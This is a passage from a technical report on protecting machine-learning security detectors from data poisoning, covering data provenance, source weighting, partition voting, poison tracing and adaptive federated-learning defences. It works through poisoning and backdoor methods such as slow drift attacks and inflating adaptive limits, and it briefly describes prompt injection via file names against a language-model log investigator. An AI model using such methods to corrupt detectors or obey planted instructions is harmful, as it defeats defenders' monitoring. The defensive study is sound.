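The guidance that the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their foreign partners issued in May 2025 covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the first of the guidance's ten steps is to verify that sources use trusted, reliable and accurate data. That step suits a purchased data set better than telemetry, because a network sensor has to record the activity of untrusted people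 to detect attacks.

### A genuine device under an attacker's control

The hardest case for provenance is an attacker who controls a genuine device that signs its records correctly. For example, an intruder might take over the file server, whose sensor holds a valid key.

An intruder who alters a sensor's software might make it report 100 megabytes of traffic instead of 340. The signature would still be valid, because the sensor's own key produced it. Attestation might expose the altered software. If it did not, the operator would need an independent measurement, such as the byte count from a router that the intruder does not control.

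But the intruder could also leave the sensor alone and make real transfers of 180 megabytes, then 200, then 220, to raise the level that the detector treats as normal. The sensor and router records would then agree because both would be accurate. All four provenance questions would have true answers, and no signature or hash could reveal a problem.

An operator can check a record against a second sensor only if both sensors recorded the event. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) recorded seven staged attacks with 11 types of telemetry. The best single source captured fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps, and combining two complementary sources improved reconstruction of the attacks by a factor of about 1.6. The study did not test for falsified records, but its results suggest that different sources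 often record different events, so an operator may have no second record to compare.

Provenance still helps against real but misleading transfers, because each one carries the file server's identity. The operator can limit how much the server contributes to training, test all its records together, and remove them if they prove harmful.

### Fields the attacker can write

These measures work only if the attacker cannot choose the identity on the record. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, examine this problem in the activity logs of a cloud storage service. The provider derives the time, network address, access key, account, storage location, action and any error code from the authenticated request. The client supplies other fields, including the name of the requested file and the user agent, which is text a program uses to identify itself. The provider records both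 kinds faithfully, so an attacker can write part of the log by making requests.

One system uses a language model to investigate visits to a decoy storage location. It groups events only by fields the provider supplies. If it grouped them by user agent, an attacker could pass for a new visitor by changing one line of text.

Fields recorded by the provider can also mislead. The attacker in this study has stolen valid credentials, so the account name in the log is correct but belongs to the victim. One account can open many sessions, each with its own temporary key. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that grouping by these keys splits one attacker into as many groups as there are sessions, while grouping by network address alone can merge unrelated people. To limit each source's share of the training data, an operator would therefore have to look up the permanent account behind each session.

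The prototype fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions. It reported the tenth as two incidents because the intruder paused for 20 minutes and the system closed each group after 15 minutes without activity. The researchers scored these results themselves, and the experiment tested investigating intrusions, not training detectors.

They worry mainly that an attacker could put instructions to the language model into a file name. They specify a defence that shortens client-supplied text and marks it as data, but the prototype does not include it. Whether the client supplied a field also matters for an ordinary detector, even though it doesn't follow instructions. A rare user agent would make an easy-to-use backdoor trigger, because the attacker can set it to anything without changing what the request does.

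### Limiting the influence of each source

The running-mean detector shows how much an operator can gain from knowing which source sent each record. Suppose 100 machines normally send equal numbers of records, and an attacker who controls five of them makes each send ten times its normal volume. Those five then produce 50 of every 145 records, or 34.5%. If r is 3 and all clean records are at 0, the mean settles at 1.58, far above the 0.2 needed for the detector to accept the harmful record at 3.2.

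If the operator gives every source the same total weight, each record from a machine that sends ten times as many records as the others counts for a tenth as much. The attacker's share of the total weight then falls to 5% and the mean settles at 0.16, so the detector still rejects the harmful record. The attacker would need to control seven machines to get it accepted, however many records each one sends.

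The table combines equal weighting with the fixed test described earlier, in which the detector learns only from records within r of a trusted baseline.

| Clean records and test | Resting point without a source limit | Resting point with equal weight per source |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0, test around the moving mean | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| Spread evenly from −3 to 3, test around the moving mean | no limit | 0.33 |
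| Either kind, fixed test | 1.03 | 0.15 |

When the clean records are spread out, the two measures together keep the mean below 0.2, but neither does so alone.

Giving every source equal weight can distort the detector's model of normal activity. A busy file server may legitimately produce ten times as many records as a laptop, and reducing its weight leaves the detector with less information about the machine that may matter most. The operator could instead limit each source to its own usual volume, but an attacker could raise that limit by slowly increasing the volume. Setting one limit for each type of machine would avoid this problem, as long as an intruder on one server could not change the limit for all servers.

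Source limits also fail if an attacker can easily create identities. If the attacker registers 45 extra machines, 50 of the 145 sources are malicious and the mean returns to 1.58, even though each source sends only a normal volume. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that when users contribute the data, one attacker may pose as many users.

Identities must be hard for attackers to create. A company can issue a certificate to each machine it installs and tie the certificate to a key in the machine's security chip. A public file-scanning service that lets anyone open an account cannot do this. It could still limit the combined weight of all unverified accounts to that of a few verified ones, but it would then learn less from honest newcomers.

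### Testing all of a source's records together

Provenance can also improve RONI, the test that rejects records if they lower a model's accuracy. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group the training records by a feature of their provenance, such as the device, user account or firmware version. They then test each group as a whole and remove it if the model does better on trusted records without it.

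With 1,000 sources, testing the data one source at a time takes as many rounds of training as testing a million records in batches of 1,000. Grouping by source also brings an attacker's records together, which makes their effect easier to see than in an ordinary batch, where a few poisoned records may be mixed with many useful ones.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two features and two classes. Compromised devices sent only poisoned records, and the rest sent only clean ones. The table compares the method with an improved version of RONI, which tests records without using their provenance.

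| Records per device | Compromised devices | Accuracy with no defence | With RONI | With provenance | With all poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |

The method usually helped a lot, but with 50 records per device and 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than having no defence. The researchers warn that wrongly removing a large group can do great harm. Their rule makes such mistakes more likely because it removes a group after any improvement in accuracy, even one small enough to be due to chance. Requiring a minimum improvement might prevent some of them.

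The amount of trusted data also mattered. In a test with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, the method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained without poisoned records.

A second version of the method works without trusted data. It splits each source's records at random into a training half and an evaluation half. When it tests a source, it also leaves that source's records out of the evaluation, so the attacker cannot use poisoned evaluation records to make the source's poisoned training records look legitimate.

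In one example, an attacker added 30 mislabelled points to 200 honest ones, which moved the boundary between two classes from about 0 to 2.84. When the evaluation set included the attacker's points, removing the poison from training appeared to reduce accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the method would have kept the poison. When the evaluation set excluded them, removing the poison raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the method identified the source correctly. Without provenance, the operator would not know which evaluation records to exclude.

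The experiments favour the defence because a real compromised server would also send its ordinary traffic, and those useful records could outweigh the poison in the accuracy score. Baracaldo and colleagues considered only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged would pass the test even if all its records came from one source. Their method treats sources as independent, and they left attacks by several cooperating sources to future work.

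Retraining once for every source takes a lot of computation when there are many sources. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes starting from the full model and approximately removing the influence of one source's data. The paper reports a test of this method on a detector of phishing pages.

### Guarantees counted in sources or months

Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method described earlier, assigns each record to a group by hashing its contents. An operator could instead hash the authenticated identity of the source, so that all records from one machine go to the same group. One compromised source could then affect only one model, and therefore only one vote, however many records it sends. Levine and Feizi's paper does not include this result, but the same reasoning applies.

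Suppose 1,000 machines are divided among 51 models, about 20 machines each, and the models vote 39 to 12 that a new flow is harmful. The verdict would stay the same with up to 13 compromised machines, even if each sent a million poisoned records. A machine stays in the same group whatever it sends, so altering a record does no more damage than adding one, unlike in the original method.

The guarantee would be weak against a flaw that machines share. If 200 sensors run the same vulnerable firmware, one attacker might take over all of them. The operator could assign groups by manufacturer or firmware version instead, but might then have only a few groups. The votes would probably also be closer than with a random split, because each model would learn the behavior of only 20 machines.

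Wang and Feizi divide the training data by date. They assume that an attacker can add or remove any number of records but cannot set a record's timestamp. A compromised sensor could break this assumption by backdating its records, so the system that receives the telemetry should timestamp it. Wang and Feizi suggest using the time when the collector first sees a record.

In this method, the operator trains a new model every month on recent data and lets the latest models vote. Suppose 24 models, each trained on one month of data, vote 20 to 4 that a file is harmful. An attack that began seven months ago can have affected at most the seven newest models. Even if all seven votes flipped, the result would still be 13 to 11. The verdict is safe from any attack that started within the last seven months, however much data it poisoned.

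The guarantee can also cover an attack that lasted a limited time and ended long ago. The number of models such an attack can affect depends on how many months of data each model trains on. A one-month attack can affect only one model if each trains on a single month of data, but it can affect 12 if each trains on the latest 12 months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorting each into one of 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, and voting by 24 monthly models reduced accuracy only slightly. For a sizeable share of headlines, the prediction was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

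These are long periods compared with the three weeks that the Boiling Frog attack needed. But the protection has a serious security drawback, because the vote delays legitimate learning as much as it delays poisoning. If a new malware family appeared three months ago, only three of the 24 models have trained on it, and the other 21 may outvote them. It would take 13 months from the family's appearance for most of the models to have trained on it.

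Old data can lose its value quickly. When Wang and Feizi trained single models on the latest 12 months of headlines instead of the latest month, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news but rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel. A vote over two years of models would suit activity that changes slowly, like travel news, but might be dangerous as the only detector of new malware.

### Tracing poison after an incident

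When poison gets past every check, the operator can start from the resulting mistake and work backwards. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that needs one misclassified input, such as a malicious program that the detector passed as harmless. It also needs the model and its complete training data. The method has three steps:

1. It calculates how forgetting each training record would change the model, and sorts the records into two clusters with similar effects.
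2. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from all the other data. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's verdict as before, the cluster is not responsible, and the method sets it aside.
3. It divides the remaining records again, and continues until it can set no more of them aside.

The second step gave a clear signal in one test on images. The model's confidence in the false verdict was about 91% at first. It rose to about 98% when the model was made to unlearn a clean cluster, and fell to about 0.1% when it was made to unlearn a poisoned one.

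Shan and colleagues also tested the method on a backdoored malware detector trained on 600,000 records from EMBER. It found 98.2% of the poisoned records, and 99.2% of the records it flagged were poisoned. Each trace took about 58 minutes. For comparison, they adapted two existing backdoor defences to the same task. One found none of the poisoned records. The other found 15.1% of them, and only 2.1% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

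Attackers who knew about the tracing method could not easily evade it. In a test on face recognition, they made the poison resemble clean data in its effect on the model. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and 95.9% of the records the method flagged were indeed poisoned. Most of these tests did not include the malware backdoor, so it is less certain how well tracing would work against a malware author who prepared for it.

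Tracing identifies suspect records, and provenance then connects them to a source. Suppose 6,000 of the 600,000 malware records are poisoned. At the measured rates, the method flags about 5,940 records, 48 of them clean. If nearly all the flagged records came from two accounts and a few dozen from others, the operator would know which two to investigate. If they came from many accounts but all passed through one forwarding program, that program would be the more likely source of the poisoning.

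Provenance also helps with the poison that tracing misses, 108 records in this example. Shan and colleagues found in an image test that the missed poison had contributed very little to the attack. But 108 in 600,000 is 18 times the poisoning rate at which Spelter and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network detector. Removing everything from the two accounts would be safer than removing only the flagged records.

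In federated learning, each update comes from a particular participant, so *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025) traces an attack to participants instead of records. Jia, Fang and colleagues argue that tracing is needed because defences used during training often work poorly when participants' data differ greatly or many participants are malicious.

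Tracing can begin only after somebody notices a mistake, which may be long after the poisoning. If an attacker plants a backdoor in March and first uses it in November, the operator needs the data the detector learned from in March, which it will no longer have if it overwrites its training set every night.

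## Defences that adapt in turn

Most of the checks described so far stay the same until an engineer changes them, so an attacker who gets past one can keep using the same method. Some newer defences adjust themselves during an attack. How much this helps depends on what the attacker can see and how quickly they can respond, so researchers often analyse the contest using game theory.

### Who moves first

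In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) observes it and picks the best reply. With the defender as leader, the problem is:

choose d to maximise DefenderReward(d, a\*), where a\* is the attack a that maximises AttackerReward(d, a)

Here d is the defender's method. The problem has the same two-level form as the poisoning problem at the start of the report, but in that problem the attacker moved first.

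In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. Suppose an operator can run only one of two checks each night. A distance check catches a few extreme records, and a limit on each source catches large numbers of mild ones. The table shows how many attacks the retrained detector would miss.

| | A few extreme records | Many mild records |
|---|---|---|
| Distance check | 0 | 60 |
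| Source limit | 90 | 0 |

If the attacker knows which check to expect, an operator who always runs the distance check misses 60 attacks that use mild records, and one who always runs the source limit misses 90 that use extreme records. Choosing at random each night, with a 60% chance of the distance check and a 40% chance of the source limit, reduces the misses to 36 on average for either type of record (0.6 × 60 for mild and 0.4 × 90 for extreme), so knowing the odds does not help the attacker.

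The operator can also expect 36 misses if both sides choose simultaneously and play as well as possible. In this game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so moving first doesn't increase the expected misses if the operator commits only to the odds of using each check. Committing to a single check adds 24 misses.

Moving first can even be an advantage when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose the attacker gains 20 from a successful poisoning and loses 80 if an audit catches it. If the operator commits to auditing a quarter of all sources, the attacker's expected gain is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 80 = −5, so it does better not to attack. Without that commitment, an operator who expected no attack would have little reason to audit, and the attacker could exploit that.

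The Stackelberg view suits telemetry because operators often leave a pipeline running for months while attackers study it. This view may be too pessimistic for a private network, where an outsider sees very little of the defence.

### Practising against simulated attackers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, apply this idea to federated learning. The server is the leader, but it does not know which type of attack it will face. One standard solution is to choose the policy that does best on average over a list of likely attacks. That policy then stays fixed, even when the participants' updates reveal more about the actual attack. Li and colleagues look instead for a policy that the server can quickly adjust:

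choose θ to maximise the average, over attack types, of Reward(θ + η g, a\*)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the defence policy, and g is the change that would have improved the policy in a sample run of training under the attack. The step size η sets how far the policy moves in that direction. The attack a\* is the attacker's best reply to the adjusted policy. The method has four stages:

1. The server starts with a small trusted sample, for example 100 images of handwritten digits. A generative model expands it into a larger set of stand-in data. The researchers used a GAN for digits and a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Other GANs generate backdoor triggers that do as much damage as possible.
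2. The server simulates a small federated system with ten participants. The simulated attackers use reinforcement learning, based on the earlier model poisoning and backdoor attacks by Li, Sun and Zheng and by Li, Wu and colleagues.
3. The attackers and the defence policy train against each other. In each of 100 iterations, the server samples ten attacks, improves them against the current defence and then updates the defence.
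4. During real training, the server continues to adjust the policy for a fixed period, such as 50 rounds for the digits. It cannot see the participants' data, so it estimates the reward from its stand-in data and from images and triggers that it reconstructs from the updates.

The policy sets only three numbers in each round: the maximum length of an update, the share of extreme values to drop before averaging each parameter, and the strength of a method for removing backdoors from the finished model.

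The researchers first tested a simpler version trained only against fixed attacks. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10, listing the shared model's accuracy and then the backdoor's success rate. The comparison defence combines FLTrust, which checks updates against trusted data, with a limit on each neuron's output.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust with neuron limits | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
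| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Model poisoning | 11.2% / 11.7% | 70.8% / 10.4% | 71.1% / 3.7% |
| Backdoor with a trigger split among participants | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Both attacks at once | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

The learned policy handled the mixed attack much better than the comparison defence, although it had been trained against the two attacks only separately. A backdoor that works one time in five could still be useful to an intruder who can try repeatedly.

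The full version was trained against attackers that learn. It adapted quickly to a fixed model poisoning attack it had not seen in training, and did only slightly worse than a policy trained on that attack. But the policy trained only on fixed attacks adapted slowly to a reinforcement learning attack when tested on the digits, and failed to adapt on the photographs.

Li and colleagues also tested the defence on the digits against two unfamiliar adaptive attacks. Accuracy was 86.9% and 87.2%, compared with 86.5% under the attack the defence had practised against. However, one of the unfamiliar attacks was the practised attack with one adjustable setting instead of three, so it was a mild test.

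Unknown backdoor triggers were harder to defend against. When the server knew the target label but not the trigger, and relied only on generated triggers, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. Reconstructing data and triggers from the participants' updates weakened the backdoor considerably.

Both the practice and the later adjustment turned out to be necessary. The table gives accuracy under one model poisoning attack.

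| Defence | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without later adjustment | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adjustment from a random starting policy | 41.3% | 37.6% |
| Both | 89.5% | 68.6% |

On the photographs, the unadjusted policy was no better than plain averaging, which reached 13.7% accuracy. Reducing the trusted sample from 100 digits to 20 lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.0%, partly because the smaller sample had no examples of two of the ten digits. A security company's sample could easily have similar gaps, since some kinds of attack are rare.

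These experiments leave out an important kind of attacker, one that retrains after the server adjusts its policy. Where Li and colleagues describe how the learning attackers trained, the attackers were defence-aware but trained only before the first real round, against the server's initial policy. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, which makes the comparisons fairer but does not show how much the results vary from run to run.

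### What the convergence theorem promises

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can improve its reward at a rate greater than ε by changing its policy slightly. The number of iterations grows as 1/ε² and the number of simulated runs per iteration as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many runs in total.

The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting defence is good. A large change of policy could still help either side, and the best available defence might still lose to the attack. The theorem also does not show whether the server can adjust quickly enough once a real attack has begun.

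The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that any gain for the attacker is a proportional loss for the defender. This fits an attacker who wants to reduce accuracy, but a backdoor attacker usually wants accuracy on ordinary data to stay high, just as the defender does. It also assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which roughly means that if no small change would improve a policy, the policy is already optimal. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has justified this condition theoretically for such problems. Finally, the theorem covers a version of the algorithm that needs second derivatives, whereas the experiments used Reptile, a shortcut that leaves them out and needs less computation.

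A separate result bounds how much worse the defence can do against an unfamiliar attack than against the attacks it practised on. The bound depends on how differently the attacks affect the whole course of training. Small differences add up over hundreds of rounds, so the bound may be too loose to help in practice.

### Deciding how much to trust each participant

In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning for a narrower task. Their system, AdaAggRL, sets how much each participant's update counts. It relies on the observation that an honest participant trains on much the same data every time, while many attackers' updates look as if their data kept changing.

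The server reconstructs a rough sample of each participant's data from its update, using 16 artificial images. It then computes four scores. Three measure how similar the participant's current data, its past data and the average data of all selected participants are to one another. The fourth measures how well the reconstruction worked.

A learned policy sets the weight of each score and the total below which the server excludes a participant. The system also penalises past exclusions. If the penalty factor is 2, a participant whom the server excludes three times in a row and then accepts counts for a quarter of its normal weight in that round.

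In the tests, 20 of 100 participants were malicious. The table shows accuracy under the reinforcement learning attack by Li, Sun and Zheng.

| Data | Best competing defence | AdaAggRL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, similar data for all participants | 73.0% | 96.6% |
| MNIST digits, uneven data | 49.0% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0% | 83.4% |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 24.0% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5% | 75.3% |

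The advantage is large, but the competing figures should be treated with some caution. Several of the lower ones, such as 15.63% and 9.38%, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the researchers measured them on very few images. The 24% on letters and digits is for FLTrust, which had resisted the same attack well in experiments by Li, Sun and Zheng. The attackers may have known more this time, since Wang and colleagues gave them detailed knowledge of the server.

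Nobody designed an attack around AdaAggRL. Wang and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest that an attacker could keep the reconstructed data stable while making the update as harmful as possible. A participant who trains on the output of one GAN might come close to this. Sun and colleagues detected attackers who used VagueGAN because their updates varied too little, whereas AdaAggRL treats stability as a sign of honesty. AdaAggRL also compares each participant's data with the others', which might still expose such attackers. In one test, it became less effective without that comparison, because some attackers' data looked stable but differed from everyone else's.

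Stability is also a less reliable sign of honesty in security telemetry than in a fixed collection of images. A company that suffers its first ransomware attack will suddenly have different data, which may be the data the shared detector needs most.

### Three defences for shared intrusion detectors

Most tests of AdaAggRL and the meta-Stackelberg defence used images. Three other defences come from research on intrusion detectors, but none of their reported tests includes an attack tailored to the defence.

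Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, have the server test every submitted model on its own trusted records. The server fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible bell-like or skewed curve, to the models' scores. For each score v, it computes

F(v) = 1 − exp(−(v/λ)^β)

and keeps a set number of models with the highest F. The scale λ and shape β are the same for every model in a round, so a higher score always gives a higher F. The server would therefore keep exactly the same models if it simply ranked them by score. The trusted records do the real work in this method, and the Weibull curve adds nothing to the selection.

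In the tests, 3 of 20 participants poisoned their traffic records. On the public data set CIC-Darknet2020, poisoning 10% of the records in one class reduced the detector's recall for that class from 76.1% to 3.6% under plain averaging. With WeiDetect, recall was 74.6%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect kept recall for the targeted class above 90%, although its overall F1 score was close to that of FLAME, an existing defence.

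The attackers could see the shared model but had no access to the server's aggregation process. An attacker who knew about WeiDetect could aim for high scores on the trusted records while planting a backdoor that those records do not reveal. This may be easier because the server selects records that a model already classifies correctly and with high confidence, which leaves out the difficult cases.

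*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) combines encrypted updates with an auditor that groups these updates into clusters. The auditor measures how far each update lies from the centre of its cluster, relative to the cluster's spread, and how much that distance has changed since the previous round. It accepts updates that meet all its limits, reduces the weight of moderately unusual ones and rejects the rest. The researchers report an accuracy of up to 99.01% on N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from nine household and office devices infected with botnet software.

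Soomro and colleagues claim in their abstract to detect "stealthy and adaptive poisoning attacks", but they exclude sophisticated adaptive attacks and cooperation between malicious participants from their threat model.

*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations maintain together. Participants add random noise to their updates to protect their data. The system compresses one layer of each participant's model, compares it with the same layer of the shared model and sorts the participants into two groups by similarity. It then averages the updates from the larger group.

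With 8 of 20 participants malicious and similar data for all, PenTiDef scored 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1 on two intrusion data sets against attacks meant to reduce overall performance. Without a defence, the scores were 0.56 to 0.71. Phan and colleagues describe two of these attacks as adaptive, but both target older defences, Krum and the median. The tests also lasted only ten rounds and the attacks began in the first, so the results provide little evidence about slow poisoning. The method always looks for two groups, so it may also discard honest participants when nobody is attacking.

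### Training a detector against evasion

Developers can also train a detector against a learning attacker before release, as in the packet-altering experiments by Rivas and colleagues. Where the detector's verdicts become training labels, this could also reduce poisoning, because fewer mislabelled records would enter the training data.

An operator can also apply the same release rule to both problems, replacing the detector only if the new version meets set limits for missed attacks and false alarms on trusted records. The operator should test the new version against earlier attackers too, since training against the latest one may weaken the detector against the others.

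A detector that withstands evasion may still be vulnerable to poisoning. Practice against poisoning is also much slower than practice against evasion, because each attempt requires retraining the detector. A faster simulation would have to leave out some details of the real pipeline, and an attacker might exploit those details.

### Varying and hiding the checks

In the example with two checks, an operator who chooses between them at random cuts the average number of missed attacks from 60 to 36, even if the attacker knows the odds. The backdoor attack by Li, Wu and colleagues failed when its simulator assumed the wrong defence, which gives some experimental support for keeping attackers unsure which defence they face.

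Choosing the check at random stops helping if the attacker learns which check will run that night. The attacker can then send mild records on the 60% of nights with the distance check and extreme ones on the rest, causing 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72 misses on average. This is worse than running the distance check every night, which results in 60 misses.

To prevent this, the operator can choose the check after the day's records have arrived. The attacker may later find out which check ran, but if each choice is independent, this does not help them predict the next night's check. The operator can also retest stored records each night with a new random choice of check. A batch of mild records that only the source limit can catch would then have about an 8% chance of surviving five nights.

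The method itself is harder to keep secret, because attackers can study each new shared model or the verdicts of a file-scanning service. The operator should therefore assume that the attacker will eventually learn the list of checks and the odds of each being chosen, and keep secret only which check comes next.

Randomness is more useful as a defence if the defender controls it. PenTiDef draws a new noise level for each participant in every round, which Phan and colleagues say makes it more robust against adaptive attackers. But the participants add the noise themselves, so a malicious one could leave it out or choose noise that suits the attack.

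Running both checks every night is better still, because in the example they would stop both attacks. Choosing one at random makes sense when running both would take too long or reject too many legitimate records.

### Poisoning the defence itself

A defence that learns from incoming data gives the attacker something else to poison. Suppose the running-mean detector replaces its fixed limit of 3 with a limit r, which it sets to twice the average distance of accepted records from the mean. Clean records are spread evenly between −3 and 3, so their average distance is 1.5 and r starts at 3.

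An attacker with a tenth of arrivals now sends records right at the limit, half of them above the mean and half below. The mean stays at 0, but the average distance rises, and r settles where

r = 2 × (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × r)

This gives r = 3.375, so the harmful record at 3.2 gets through. An operator who compared the mean with a trusted baseline would see nothing wrong. The attack would have failed if r had been fixed at 3.

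SecureDyn-FL has a similar weakness in principle. In each round, its auditor mixes the old description of the clusters with a new one:

new description = α × old description + (1 − α) × latest estimate

This is the running mean's update rule, with s = 1 − α. The limits also depend on the distances of earlier updates that the auditor judged normal. Soomro and colleagues argue that tracking changes from round to round reduces the effect of slow attacks. But a patient attacker could keep each change small, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

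The meta-Stackelberg defence learns from updates that arrive during real attacks, and some of its reconstructed data may come from malicious participants. An attacker could behave mildly while the server adjusts its policy and begin the real attack afterwards. None of the main tests by Li and colleagues used an attack designed to wait like this.

An operator can limit the damage by restricting how far a defence may adjust itself. In the running-mean example, capping r at 3.1 would keep the harmful record out as long as the mean stays at 0. If normal activity really becomes more varied, an engineer would have to approve a higher cap. The operator can also save each version of the defence's settings and keep an older version running for comparison, as with the detector itself.

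### What a fair test must specify

Researchers can call almost any attack adaptive, so a test of an adaptive defence has to state exactly what the attacker could do.

| Condition | What the test should state |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker knows the method, its settings, the trusted data and the odds of any random choice |
| Feedback | What the attacker sees after each attempt, how soon, and how often it is wrong |
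| Budget | How many records, sources or participants the attacker controls, whether they can cooperate, and who sets the labels |
| Time | How many rounds of retraining the test covers, including rounds after the defence stops adjusting |
| Retraining | How much the attacker can practise after each change to the defence, both in simulation and on the real system |

The length of the test can change the result. In the earlier example, an attacker with one answer a week needed five weeks to find the detector's limit. An operator who changed the limit every four weeks would do so before the attacker found it, while changing it every ten weeks would leave the attacker about five weeks of well-aimed poisoning each time. A four-week test would end before the attacker found the limit under either schedule, so it would not show the difference.

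After each change, the researchers should let the attacker retrain and report how many real rounds the attack takes to recover. They should repeat this with several random seeds and include at least one type of attack that the defence has not been trained against. They also need to check that the attacker's training works, for example by running it against an undefended system, because reinforcement learning is hard to tune and a badly trained attacker can make a weak defence look strong.
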